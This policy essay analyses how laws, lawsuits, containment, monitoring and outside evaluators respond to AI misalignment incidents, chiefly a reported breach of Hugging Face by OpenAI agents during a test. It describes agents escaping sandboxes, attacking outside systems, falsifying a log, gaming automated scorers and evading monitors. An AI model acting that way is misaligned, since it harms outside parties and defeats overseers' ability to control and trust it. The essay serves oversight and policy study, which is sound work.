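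After the breach, the lawmakers who wrote the state laws sought more than reporting. On September 4, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and the lawmaker who wrote a similar Illinois law asked AI companies to negotiate an independently verified pact on the pace of development. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them describing the agents' behavior as a "warning shot". They could have promoted only the reporting rules they already had, but they proposed a different instrument. This is some evidence against the garbage-can account, although they said the pact should not replace government action.

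### Reports filed and what the recipients can do

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but no public count of the reports filed under it appears to exist as of early December. The governor's office referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), but how many of these led to a report is unknown. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its annual summary until 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028. The European Commission published a template for serious-incident reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*), but no completed report seems to be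 public. Developers may have filed very little, or the offices may have kept the filings confidential.

An analyst could learn different things from each form. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. It does not require an explanation of why the model behaved as it did. A signatory of the EU Code must eventually supply a root cause analysis that describes the model's outputs, the inputs and any safeguards that failed or that the model got around. This analysis can be left out of the initial report and supplied in the updates due at least every four weeks, or in a final report up to 60 days after the incident is resolved. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a diagnosis of misalignment, and it applies only to events that count as serious incidents.

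The recipients' powers also vary. California's office must review developers' reports and may send them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. SB 53 does not let it order an investigation or a change in training. Attorney General Rob Bonta, rather than the office, sued OpenAI in November over its agents' cyberattacks. New York's office will be able to write rules, charge large developers for its costs and recommend changes to the law. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for each later one. A developer counts as large if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, so the first penalty cannot exceed 0.2% of that revenue.

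The AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models and require them to reduce risks. A report on the Hugging Face breach filed by July 25 would have arrived eight days before those powers began. Staffing may limit the Office more than the law does. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that constant deadlines had left nobody at the Office responsible for tracking the frontier of AI development.

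California's Office of Emergency Services lists SB 53's reporting duties on the web page of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. This is weak evidence that the center's analysts will read the reports. If they do, they should know how to trace a break-in, but they may need help from other colleagues to work out why a model falsified a log when there had been no attack.

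## Cyber controls applied to misaligned systems

Security specialists have many tools for preventing break-ins, and officials can easily turn to them when the intruder is an AI agent. "Cyber controls" loosely refers to at least five of these tools. Their designers had different human adversaries in mind, so the tools fail in different ways when there is no human adversary.

### Five controls and their intended targets

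- Weight protection keeps thieves, such as foreign spies or rival companies, from copying a model's weights. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model, among its precautions for GPT-6 Astra.
- Isolation confines software that nobody fully trusts. OpenAI describes its "sandboxes" as isolated virtual computers that carry out a model's actions and restrict what they can affect outside.
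- Access limits keep dangerous abilities away from hostile customers. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes a program with two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models for defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers specialized models that refuse fewer risky requests.
- Export controls keep sensitive goods, software and technical information from foreign adversaries, above all their armed forces.
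- Computer-access law lets prosecutors and victims take action against people who enter computers without permission.

Isolation needs the least adaptation because engineers already used it against software that might misbehave by itself. The other four controls depend on identifying a person or organization to keep out or hold responsible.

### When the intruder belongs to the developer

An AI agent starts inside the developer's network, using computers and tools that the developer has given it. Unlike a human hacker attacking from outside, it does not have to get past the defenses that keep intruders out.

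Access limits restrict who can use a model. In the Hugging Face breach, the user was OpenAI, which would be on any list of approved users of its own models, so even the strictest limits on customers would not have stopped the test.

The threat of punishment can deter a hacker because she has money and liberty to lose. A model has neither, and although its developer can train it to respect the law, passing a statute doesn't have that effect by itself. The threat can work only on the developer, which may not know what its agents are doing.

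What the intruder knew and who gave permission also matter legally, and with an agent, both the knowledge and the permission are split between parties. METR found that some agents recognized the attack as outside their task, while OpenAI's staff learned of it only afterwards. OpenAI had authorized its agents to hack targets in a test, but only Hugging Face could authorize them to enter its computers.

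Finally, banning a hacker removes the source of the danger from that system, but disconnecting an agent only ends the attack. Training gave the model a tendency to act this way, which other copies will share and successors may too. OpenAI has deactivated the unreleased model that played a key role in the breach, according to Fortune (2026), but the training methods behind it need to be corrected separately.

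The answers in this table are inferences from how each control works.

| Control | Can it still limit the damage? | Can it change the disposition? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight protection | Yes, if a model tries to copy itself and cannot get the keys | No |
| Isolation | Yes, for as long as it holds | No |
| Access limits | Somewhat, since fewer people run the model | No |
| Export controls | Rarely, mainly when they lead a company to withdraw a model | No |
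| Computer-access law | Only by making the developer more careful | Indirectly, if fear of a judgment leads the developer to change its training |

### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model at this level as one that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

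Both conditions measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. The models that broke into Hugging Face had not reached the Critical level. A less capable model with a worse disposition can therefore cause a serious incident without triggering the strongest precautions.

OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue. This solution was partly reused from biology, where the company had strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached a similar threshold. OpenAI said in 2026 that it was "applying the same principle here".

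But OpenAI named two ways in which Astra could cause severe harm, through malicious users and through its own unauthorized actions, and prepared different measures for each. To counter malicious users, it trained the model to refuse more requests. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To counter the model's own unauthorized actions, OpenAI changed its alignment training and added monitors that can stop a task. It did not offer the access limits as an answer to misalignment. These separate measures count against the claim that people attach existing controls to problems without regard to whether they fit.

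Access limits can even increase the danger from a misaligned model if the company relaxes other safeguards for trusted users. A well-meaning security firm might receive a model that refuses fewer requests, and the model might then exceed its instructions. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra reduces this risk because it covers all outside use of the model with tools.

Keeping models from defenders also makes it harder for them to respond to incidents. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, said that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during their own incident. He thought Daybreak Blue would close this gap. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI had opposed confining such capabilities to "a small number of selected organizations". Its staged release of Astra is a compromise between that position and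 its fear of misuse.

### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

The US government's use of export controls against Anthropic began with a fear of misuse, as far as outsiders can tell. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including those in the United States and even Anthropic's own employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

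Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. He cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive passed the information to officials. Anthropic called the weakness narrow.

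Other accounts complicate this explanation. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a security researcher who saw the work considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak. He also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said the government had never raised that issue. In all these accounts, the danger comes from people who might use the models, and nobody reported that either model had acted on its own.

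On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, after a review of the security concerns. The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

The control fit the government's apparent worry better than it fit the technology. Hoefer explains that export rules were developed for separate transfers of an identifiable item, such as a file. An online model, however, answers requests continuously, and its weights may never leave the country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel for the department to treat access to a model as an export.

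Officials probably chose export law partly because it was available. Only ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary review of new models, but that review could not compel Anthropic to do anything, whereas export law carried civil and criminal penalties. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* reports that Anthropic agrees the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, statutory process "grounded in technical facts". No such process existed in June, so officials who wanted to act within days had few other options. This is closer to deliberately reusing an imperfect tool than to ignoring whether it fit the problem.

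The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act later connected the export controls to misalignment by citing them alongside the Hugging Face breach, FedScoop reported. A similar license requirement for OpenAI would not have stopped the breach, because the agents were working in an internal test and the company had not transferred them to a foreign customer. The requirement could also have slowed the response. Under the June 12 letter, a foreign alignment researcher at Anthropic would have needed a license to work with the models she was trying to correct.

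### The computer-access lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29 over the Hugging Face breach. The suit relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint at length. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

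The word "knowingly" is the main difficulty. LASST could try to prove that people at OpenAI knew what the agents would do, but the company didn't trace the intrusion to its agents until a week after the attack. LASST could also argue that the agents' knowledge counts as the company's, or that OpenAI's staff avoided finding out. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the complaint alleges both that the agents acted "knowingly" and that employees or officers caused the access with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

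A newer California law, Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 1, 2026, helps with part of the problem by barring developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. But the older law still requires proof of knowledge. At the September Senate hearing, Paul Ohm said that autonomous systems raise difficult questions for criminal statutes that depend on human intent. He told Liu that existing laws might apply to the breach but would produce "a lot of confusing case law".

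LASST also has to show that it was harmed. The group does not claim that anyone hacked it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). It brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law and says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief officials and the public. OpenAI could reply that diverted staff time is a weak basis for a lawsuit, and that section 1714.46 refers to harm that AI has caused "to the plaintiff". LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face was not going to.

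The complaint addresses the cause of the breach more directly than its reliance on an old hacking law might suggest. It blames OpenAI for switching off cyber safeguards and for giving agents tasks they could not solve as intended. Whitmer told Lotz he hoped an injunction would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the complaint cites other incidents to argue that the agents will probably break out again.

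LASST asks the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorization, whether directly or through its agents. It seeks no damages. If the court granted this injunction and the same breach happened again, OpenAI could once more say it had not known. The injunction would still make ignorance harder to excuse, and it would let OpenAI choose how to comply, whether by improving its containment or its training.

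### The September incident and pause

OpenAI's containment failed again in September, when one of its research models gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. The company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, says OpenAI contained the incident and resumed training on October 1 with internet access barred. California Political Review instead links the 11-day pause to the news that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

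OpenAI had already strengthened its defenses that summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes new controls meant to ensure that no single failure could give a model unauthorized internet access. The September incident shows that a developer can give containment its full attention for two months and still be surprised, but it does not show that the finished design was bad, because OpenAI had only started to put some of these controls in place.

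During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company says it repaired. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that no route to the internet remained that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

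Outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had also found several weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then the company had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. OpenAI's containment had clearly had gaps for some time, although the reviews and notices also show that people were finding them.

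### The case for containment

The best argument for containment is that it works even when the cause of a break-in is unknown. Investigators may disagree for months about whether the cause was misuse, an accident or misalignment, but a sandbox that holds will protect outsiders in all three cases.

It also gives staff more time to respond. The complaint quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to administrator-level access. OpenAI learned of its agents' role about a week later. Its new monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If such a system had detected the first step in July, staff could have stopped the attack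 about 12 hours before the agents gained administrator-level access.

This monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Because the system examines a model's reasoning as well as its actions, it also provides some information about the causes of misbehavior. OpenAI calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehavior and says monitoring helps show where alignment needs work.

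A simple calculation shows why containment is valuable but hard to rely on alone. The formula for seeing a rare behavior in test runs also gives the chance that at least one of m escape attempts succeeds, if each succeeds independently with probability c:

1 − (1 − c)ᵐ

In a simulation based on the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time. At that rate, 1,200 agents would make 672 attempts. If the sandbox stopped 99.9% of them, an invented figure, the chance of at least one escape would still be 49%. Stopping 99.99% would cut that chance to 6.5%, while reducing the share of agents that try to 1%, with the original sandbox, would cut it to 1.2%.

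A developer would want both improvements, but a better disposition stays with the model wherever it runs, including on a customer's computer with no sandbox. The calculation also overstates how well containment works, because the agents in July shared what they had learned, so one agent's success could help hundreds of others.

### Whether closing the gap counted as solving the problem

People who treat misalignment as a security failure may stop once they have fixed the security flaw, without correcting the model's disposition to misbehave. Engineers can patch a flaw and test the patch, but tests can only estimate how often a model misbehaves, so there is no clear point at which work on its disposition is finished. A company under pressure to resume work, or an agency under pressure to close a case, will find it easier to declare the security repair finished.

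After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said in August that it was also improving the systems that score a model's behavior in training, so that they would better detect and discourage unsafe acts. It was also training models to be more honest and less inclined to exploit weaknesses in how they are graded. These changes fit the known causes of the breach well, which included the rewards in training and the agents' preoccupation with the automated scorer.

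Some evidence suggests that the changes worked. Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems in the simulation, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 56% of tests. OpenAI also ran both models on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from changes made after July, because Astra was already in development by then and OpenAI credits several long-running projects.

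These are OpenAI's own figures, and a result of zero does not rule out a rare behavior. Astra's behavior appears to have improved, but it has also become harder to check. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to.

The September pause looks more like a case of closing the gap. OpenAI's account of what it did before resuming training covers software flaws, network restrictions, monitoring and the ability to shut models down. It does not mention changing the model that had sought internet access or finding out why it did so. Alignment work may well have continued in the meantime, and 11 days is very little time to retrain a model. OpenAI also decided that month not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, so the company was not treating misalignment purely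 as a security problem. But on the published account, better containment was enough to restart training.

Anthropic views its own three incidents as closer to operational failures, which carries a similar risk. Anthropic did need clearer instructions and a properly closed test environment, but this view draws attention to those fixes and gives people less reason to ask why Opus 4.7 carried on.

Outsiders pressed OpenAI on more than security. The public-interest groups that asked Congress for an investigation blamed the company's choices about what its models could do and how it tested them. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) describes a letter in which Hawley asked Altman for the reasoning behind OpenAI's leaders' decisions, and also "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" A liability rule could give OpenAI a reason to keep working on its models' dispositions after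 it had repaired the sandbox, but only if the rule did not excuse companies that did not know what their agents were doing.

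## Whether the process can be managed

Cohen and colleagues ended their 1972 paper by suggesting that people could understand the garbage-can process and, "to some extent", manage it. They did not expect organizations to escape it, since many cannot get rid of unclear goals or poorly understood methods. In some settings, such as pure research, Cohen and colleagues thought nobody should try to. Governments dealing with misalignment can't wait for scientists to settle why AI systems misbehave, but they may be able to influence which measures are matched with which problems.

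### Advice for people inside the process

Cohen and March gave practical advice in their 1974 book *Leadership and Ambiguity*, a study of American college presidents. Maister's *Garbage Can Decision Making* (1983) summarizes their eight tactics and mentions their "semiapology" for how Machiavellian the advice was.

One tactic is to persist. As Bitting explains in *Managing in an Organized Anarchy*, different people and concerns are present each time an organization considers a proposal, so a rejection is rarely final. New York's legislature gave up its broad definition of an AI safety incident, for example, but a legislator could propose it again in 2027, to colleagues who have since seen the Hugging Face breach.

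Another tactic is to provide garbage cans. Cohen and March thought enforcing rules of relevance was pointless, because people will bring unrelated grievances to any meeting. They advised leaders to supply another topic to absorb those grievances, ideally as the first item on the agenda. For instance, the chair of a hearing on escaped AI agents could schedule an earlier session on competition with China and keep the hearing itself focused on the agents.

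The same tactic can get rid of a problem that deserves attention. On October 4, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Force will consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organizations and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. An official who found misalignment inconvenient could refer it to the Force and finish her bill without addressing the problem, which would be a decision by flight.

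Cohen and March also advised leaders to write the official history of past decisions, since whoever interprets the past influences what happens next. OpenAI alone wrote the account of how training had contributed to the Hugging Face breach.

These tactics help a person get a proposal adopted whether or not it fits the problem. A sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act could use them just as effectively as someone with a better bill. Improving the fit requires changes to the process, such as restricting access, reducing load, preparing proposals earlier and agreeing on responses in advance.

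### A body charged with misalignment

If Congress gave a single committee responsibility for AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, nobody could move the problem to a more convenient bill, and the committee would have to deal with it or visibly fail to. The simulations are a weak reason to create such a committee because their results conflict. Restricted access left fewer problems unsolved in the 1972 program, though problems waited longer, but it left more unsolved in Fioretti and Lomi's rebuild.

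A better reason for a specialized body is that misalignment is hard to recognize. If an AI agent breaks into a system, security officials may treat the incident as a hack, and consumer officials may treat it as a product fault. A specialized body could take every serious case in which an agent crosses a security boundary, then pass on those that turn out to be misuse or accidents.

The drawback is that everything depends on one body's schedule, skill and authority. If it is busy or its chair has lost interest, no one else can act. Other committees would also lose influence, so their leaders would probably resist the change.

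The Super Intelligence Force's remit covers nearly everything about AI, so it is not such a body. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that one of the force's tasks is to consider whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. The force therefore began with existing instruments, although liability might fit some of the cases.

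### Reducing the load

State lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*. The bills covered subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI systems. The primer sorts AI's harms into six categories and criticizes the media for describing all of this as "AI legislation". Colorado's law on biased automated decisions and California's SB 53 on catastrophic risk have both been called landmark AI laws, although they have almost nothing in common.

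The number of bills is only a rough measure of load, because a bill is an occasion for a decision, not a problem. Spread evenly, 1,200 bills would be 24 per state, which a legislature could probably manage. But if colleagues send every bill with "AI" in the title to the few members and staff who understand advanced AI, the strain falls on them. Cohen and colleagues expected a heavier load in organizations that problems could enter easily, and a committee on "AI" would be very easy to enter. Sorting bills by the harm they address might therefore help more than reducing their number.

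Individual advocates have a reason to add to the load. Another of Cohen and March's tactics, as Maister relates, is to overload the system with proposals, because opponents cannot stop them all. About one in eight of the 2025 bills became law. If an advocate had ten bills, each with that chance of passing independently of the others, the chance that at least one would pass is about 74%. Real bills are not independent, but advocates still have an incentive to propose many. If they all did so, legislators would have less time to check whether any bill fit.

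States can also reduce the load by copying each other. When New York aligned its RAISE Act with SB 53, companies and officials had one fewer definition of an incident to learn. But New York also copied triggers that had too little to do with misalignment, and four months later those triggers did not cover the Hugging Face breach. A federal law that overrode state rules would reduce the load further, but it would prevent one state from correcting another's mistake.

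### Preparing a proposal that fits

Policy windows are short, so it is best to test a proposal against different kinds of failure before a window opens. Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within an AI company, are the best recent example of a prepared proposal that fit the problem.

On September 29, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Before the breach, others had criticized such tests because a model can do harm inside the company before release, much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, and models may recognize a test. Apollo Research wanted to be an embedded evaluator and became one seven weeks later, so it had an interest in the outcome. Still, unlike the sponsors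 of the AI Kill Switch Act, it explained which feature of the incident its remedy would address.

Work spent on preparation may be wasted, and people tend to prepare for the most recent event, as OpenAI did with its proposed addition to SB 53. Drafters could guard against this tendency by testing each proposal on several different kinds of cases, such as the Hugging Face breach, a falsified log and Australia's Medicare portal.

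### Deciding the response in advance

A legislature can also write a rule that specifies in advance what evidence will trigger what response. The match between problem and solution then depends less on who takes part in the decision once something happens. SB 53 does this only in part, since most of its triggers require serious harm and the response is a report.

A stronger rule might apply whenever an agent in training got past a network restriction. The developer would have to stop the run, keep the agent's written reasoning, and let outside investigators look for the cause before restarting. By May 26, agents at OpenAI had reached the internet and a team had noticed, so the rule would have applied more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

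The difficulty is deciding how much evidence should be enough. In the simplest case, a pause is worthwhile if:

p × L > C

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause costs a company $10 million and would prevent a serious incident that does $500 million of harm. Pausing is then worthwhile if the warning signs have more than a 2% chance of leading to that incident. But if the company expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, it will want to pause only when the chance is above 10%. A company that writes its own trigger for pausing will therefore tend to set it too high, even if it estimates the risk honestly.

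Triggers also have drawbacks that the formula leaves out. A developer might monitor less closely to avoid finding evidence that would stop its work. Drafters cannot list behaviors that nobody has imagined, and a fixed response may not suit the cause of the behavior. Requiring an investigation as part of the response reduces this last problem, because people can choose a longer-term remedy after they know more.

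### Safety cases and embedded evaluators

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed preparing one before a large training run. This timing suits misalignment well because the developer has to make its argument before training can produce misaligned behavior, without waiting for someone to notice an incident.

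The weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it, using evidence from earlier models and smaller tests. One written in April would probably not have mentioned that agents might turn a package service into a message board. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial remedy, in which outsiders try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. It also warns that such work "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

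Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun to admit outsiders by December, on different terms. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it has started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR will publish its results. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR staff have desks at the company and much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. They cannot see customer data or legally protected exchanges with lawyers, and they do not normally see the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

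OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work is closer to the cause of misalignment than that of any bill proposed after the breach:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can bring such behavior out, whether it happens in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
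- METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.
- Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behavior.

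The access is narrower than Sam Altman's September promise implied. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read its internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programs exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

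Informal conversation matters because an evaluator who could read staff messages in June would have been more likely to recognize what the agents' message board meant than one who had to request each interview.

Staff may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI fired three employees before the program began, and two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

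Another difficulty is that Anthropic pays Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such ties. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for an authority that can order changes, whereas METR can only publish.

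### Annual audits and the White House accord

Illinois's frontier AI law provides for annual audits. These take place even when nobody has noticed a problem, but a year is a long time in AI development. At OpenAI, only 46 days passed between May 26 and the start of the attack on Hugging Face. An annual audit on a random date would have had about a 13% chance of falling in that period. A later audit could still have helped find the cause if the auditor could examine models that the company used only internally.

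The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, also relies on audits. Baker Botts lists the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to ensure that the company fixes what the auditors find. The controls are supposed to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. So the signatories addressed the kind of event that had just happened, even though audits and board committees are standard corporate tools.

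The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, but it was still voluntary in early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates set on December 3. By December 31, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards and aim to have held the first meeting of the board committee.

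One program can count toward several promises. OpenAI said its embedded assessments supported its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of September 12. He welcomes the program and its choice of partners, but thinks the company appears to be retreating from that pledge.

The answers in this table are inferences from how each measure works.

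| Question | Safety case before training | Embedded evaluators | Annual audit | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the trigger fire? | Yes, if every large run requires one | Yes, if the behavior falls within their scope and their stay | Once a year, whatever has happened | Only if a company's own monitoring works |
| Would it yield information about the cause? | Some, mostly predictions | Yes, if they can see training records and talk to staff | Perhaps, depending on its scope | Not necessarily, since auditors check controls |
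| Does it reach the place where the behavior arises? | Yes | Yes | Only if it covers internal models | Yes, since it covers training |
| Does its remedy change the cause? | Only if a weak case leads the developer to change the run | Only if the company acts on the findings | Only if the company acts on the findings | Only if the board insists |

Embedded evaluators do best, mainly because they can learn about causes. None of the four measures can itself change how a company trains its models.

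### The case for loose matching

All of this assumes that a better match between problem and measure is worth pursuing when the decision is made. Ganz (2021) casts doubt on this in *Adaptive Rationality, Garbage Cans, and the Policy Process*, noting that Congress had a historic record of achievement in the 1960s and 1970s, when its procedures looked chaotic, and accomplished little in the early 2000s, when it was more orderly.

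Ganz uses a theoretical model to compare decentralized lawmaking with control by a benevolent dictator. His result depends on "rugged uncertainty", in which similar policies can have very different outcomes and nobody can predict which will work. A dictator who improves one policy step by step may then settle on something mediocre without trying a better but quite different one. Legislators who come and go, and who disagree moderately, keep trying different policies while building on what works.

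Misalignment may well be this kind of problem. Researchers do not know whether outside evaluation, monitoring or liability will reduce it most, so trying all three has some value. Levine's defense of committed advocates supports the same conclusion, though he adds that an organization should hold them responsible for helping to carry out their ideas.

But exploration works only if people find out what failed. California keeps its incident reports confidential, companies decide how much to publish about their own tests, and the worst failures may be too rare or too damaging to learn from. Ganz's argument therefore supports trying many measures more than it supports leaving them unexamined. The argument also requires disagreement to be moderate, and disagreement over AI safety in Congress still is, since the main bills have sponsors from both parties.

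A related defense is that an ill-fitting rule can become useful later, because it may create an office, a body of data and legal powers that officials can redirect once they understand the problem. SB 53 offers some support. When it missed the Hugging Face breach, California already had a statute to amend and an office to receive reports, and starting from nothing would probably have taken longer.

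### Refitting or delay

The danger is that an ill-fitting rule satisfies the demand for action, and nobody returns to it. Sponsors will usually say that they intend to improve a rule later, so their intentions are poor evidence. Their subsequent decisions are more useful:

- If officials are refitting the rule, its trigger or remedy will change after an investigation identifies a cause. In California, the test is whether legislators enact the wider reporting duties that the governor's panel recommended.
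- Its staff will begin to work on the new problem. Analysts who receive incident reports would ask why a model deceived its developer, for example, and not only how it got into a computer.
- Supporters of stronger measures will build on the rule. If opponents instead cite it as a reason to wait, and legislators then drop a better-fitting bill, the rule has caused delay.

The accord will be an early test. Companies could meet both deadlines by naming a team, an auditor and a committee, without changing how they train or release models. An auditor's finding that led one of them to alter a training run or postpone a release would be good evidence that the accord had become more than a promise. If Congress let the FRONTIER Act's audits lapse because the accord already provided for auditors, that would be evidence of delay, especially if the accord was still voluntary and its auditors had published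 nothing.
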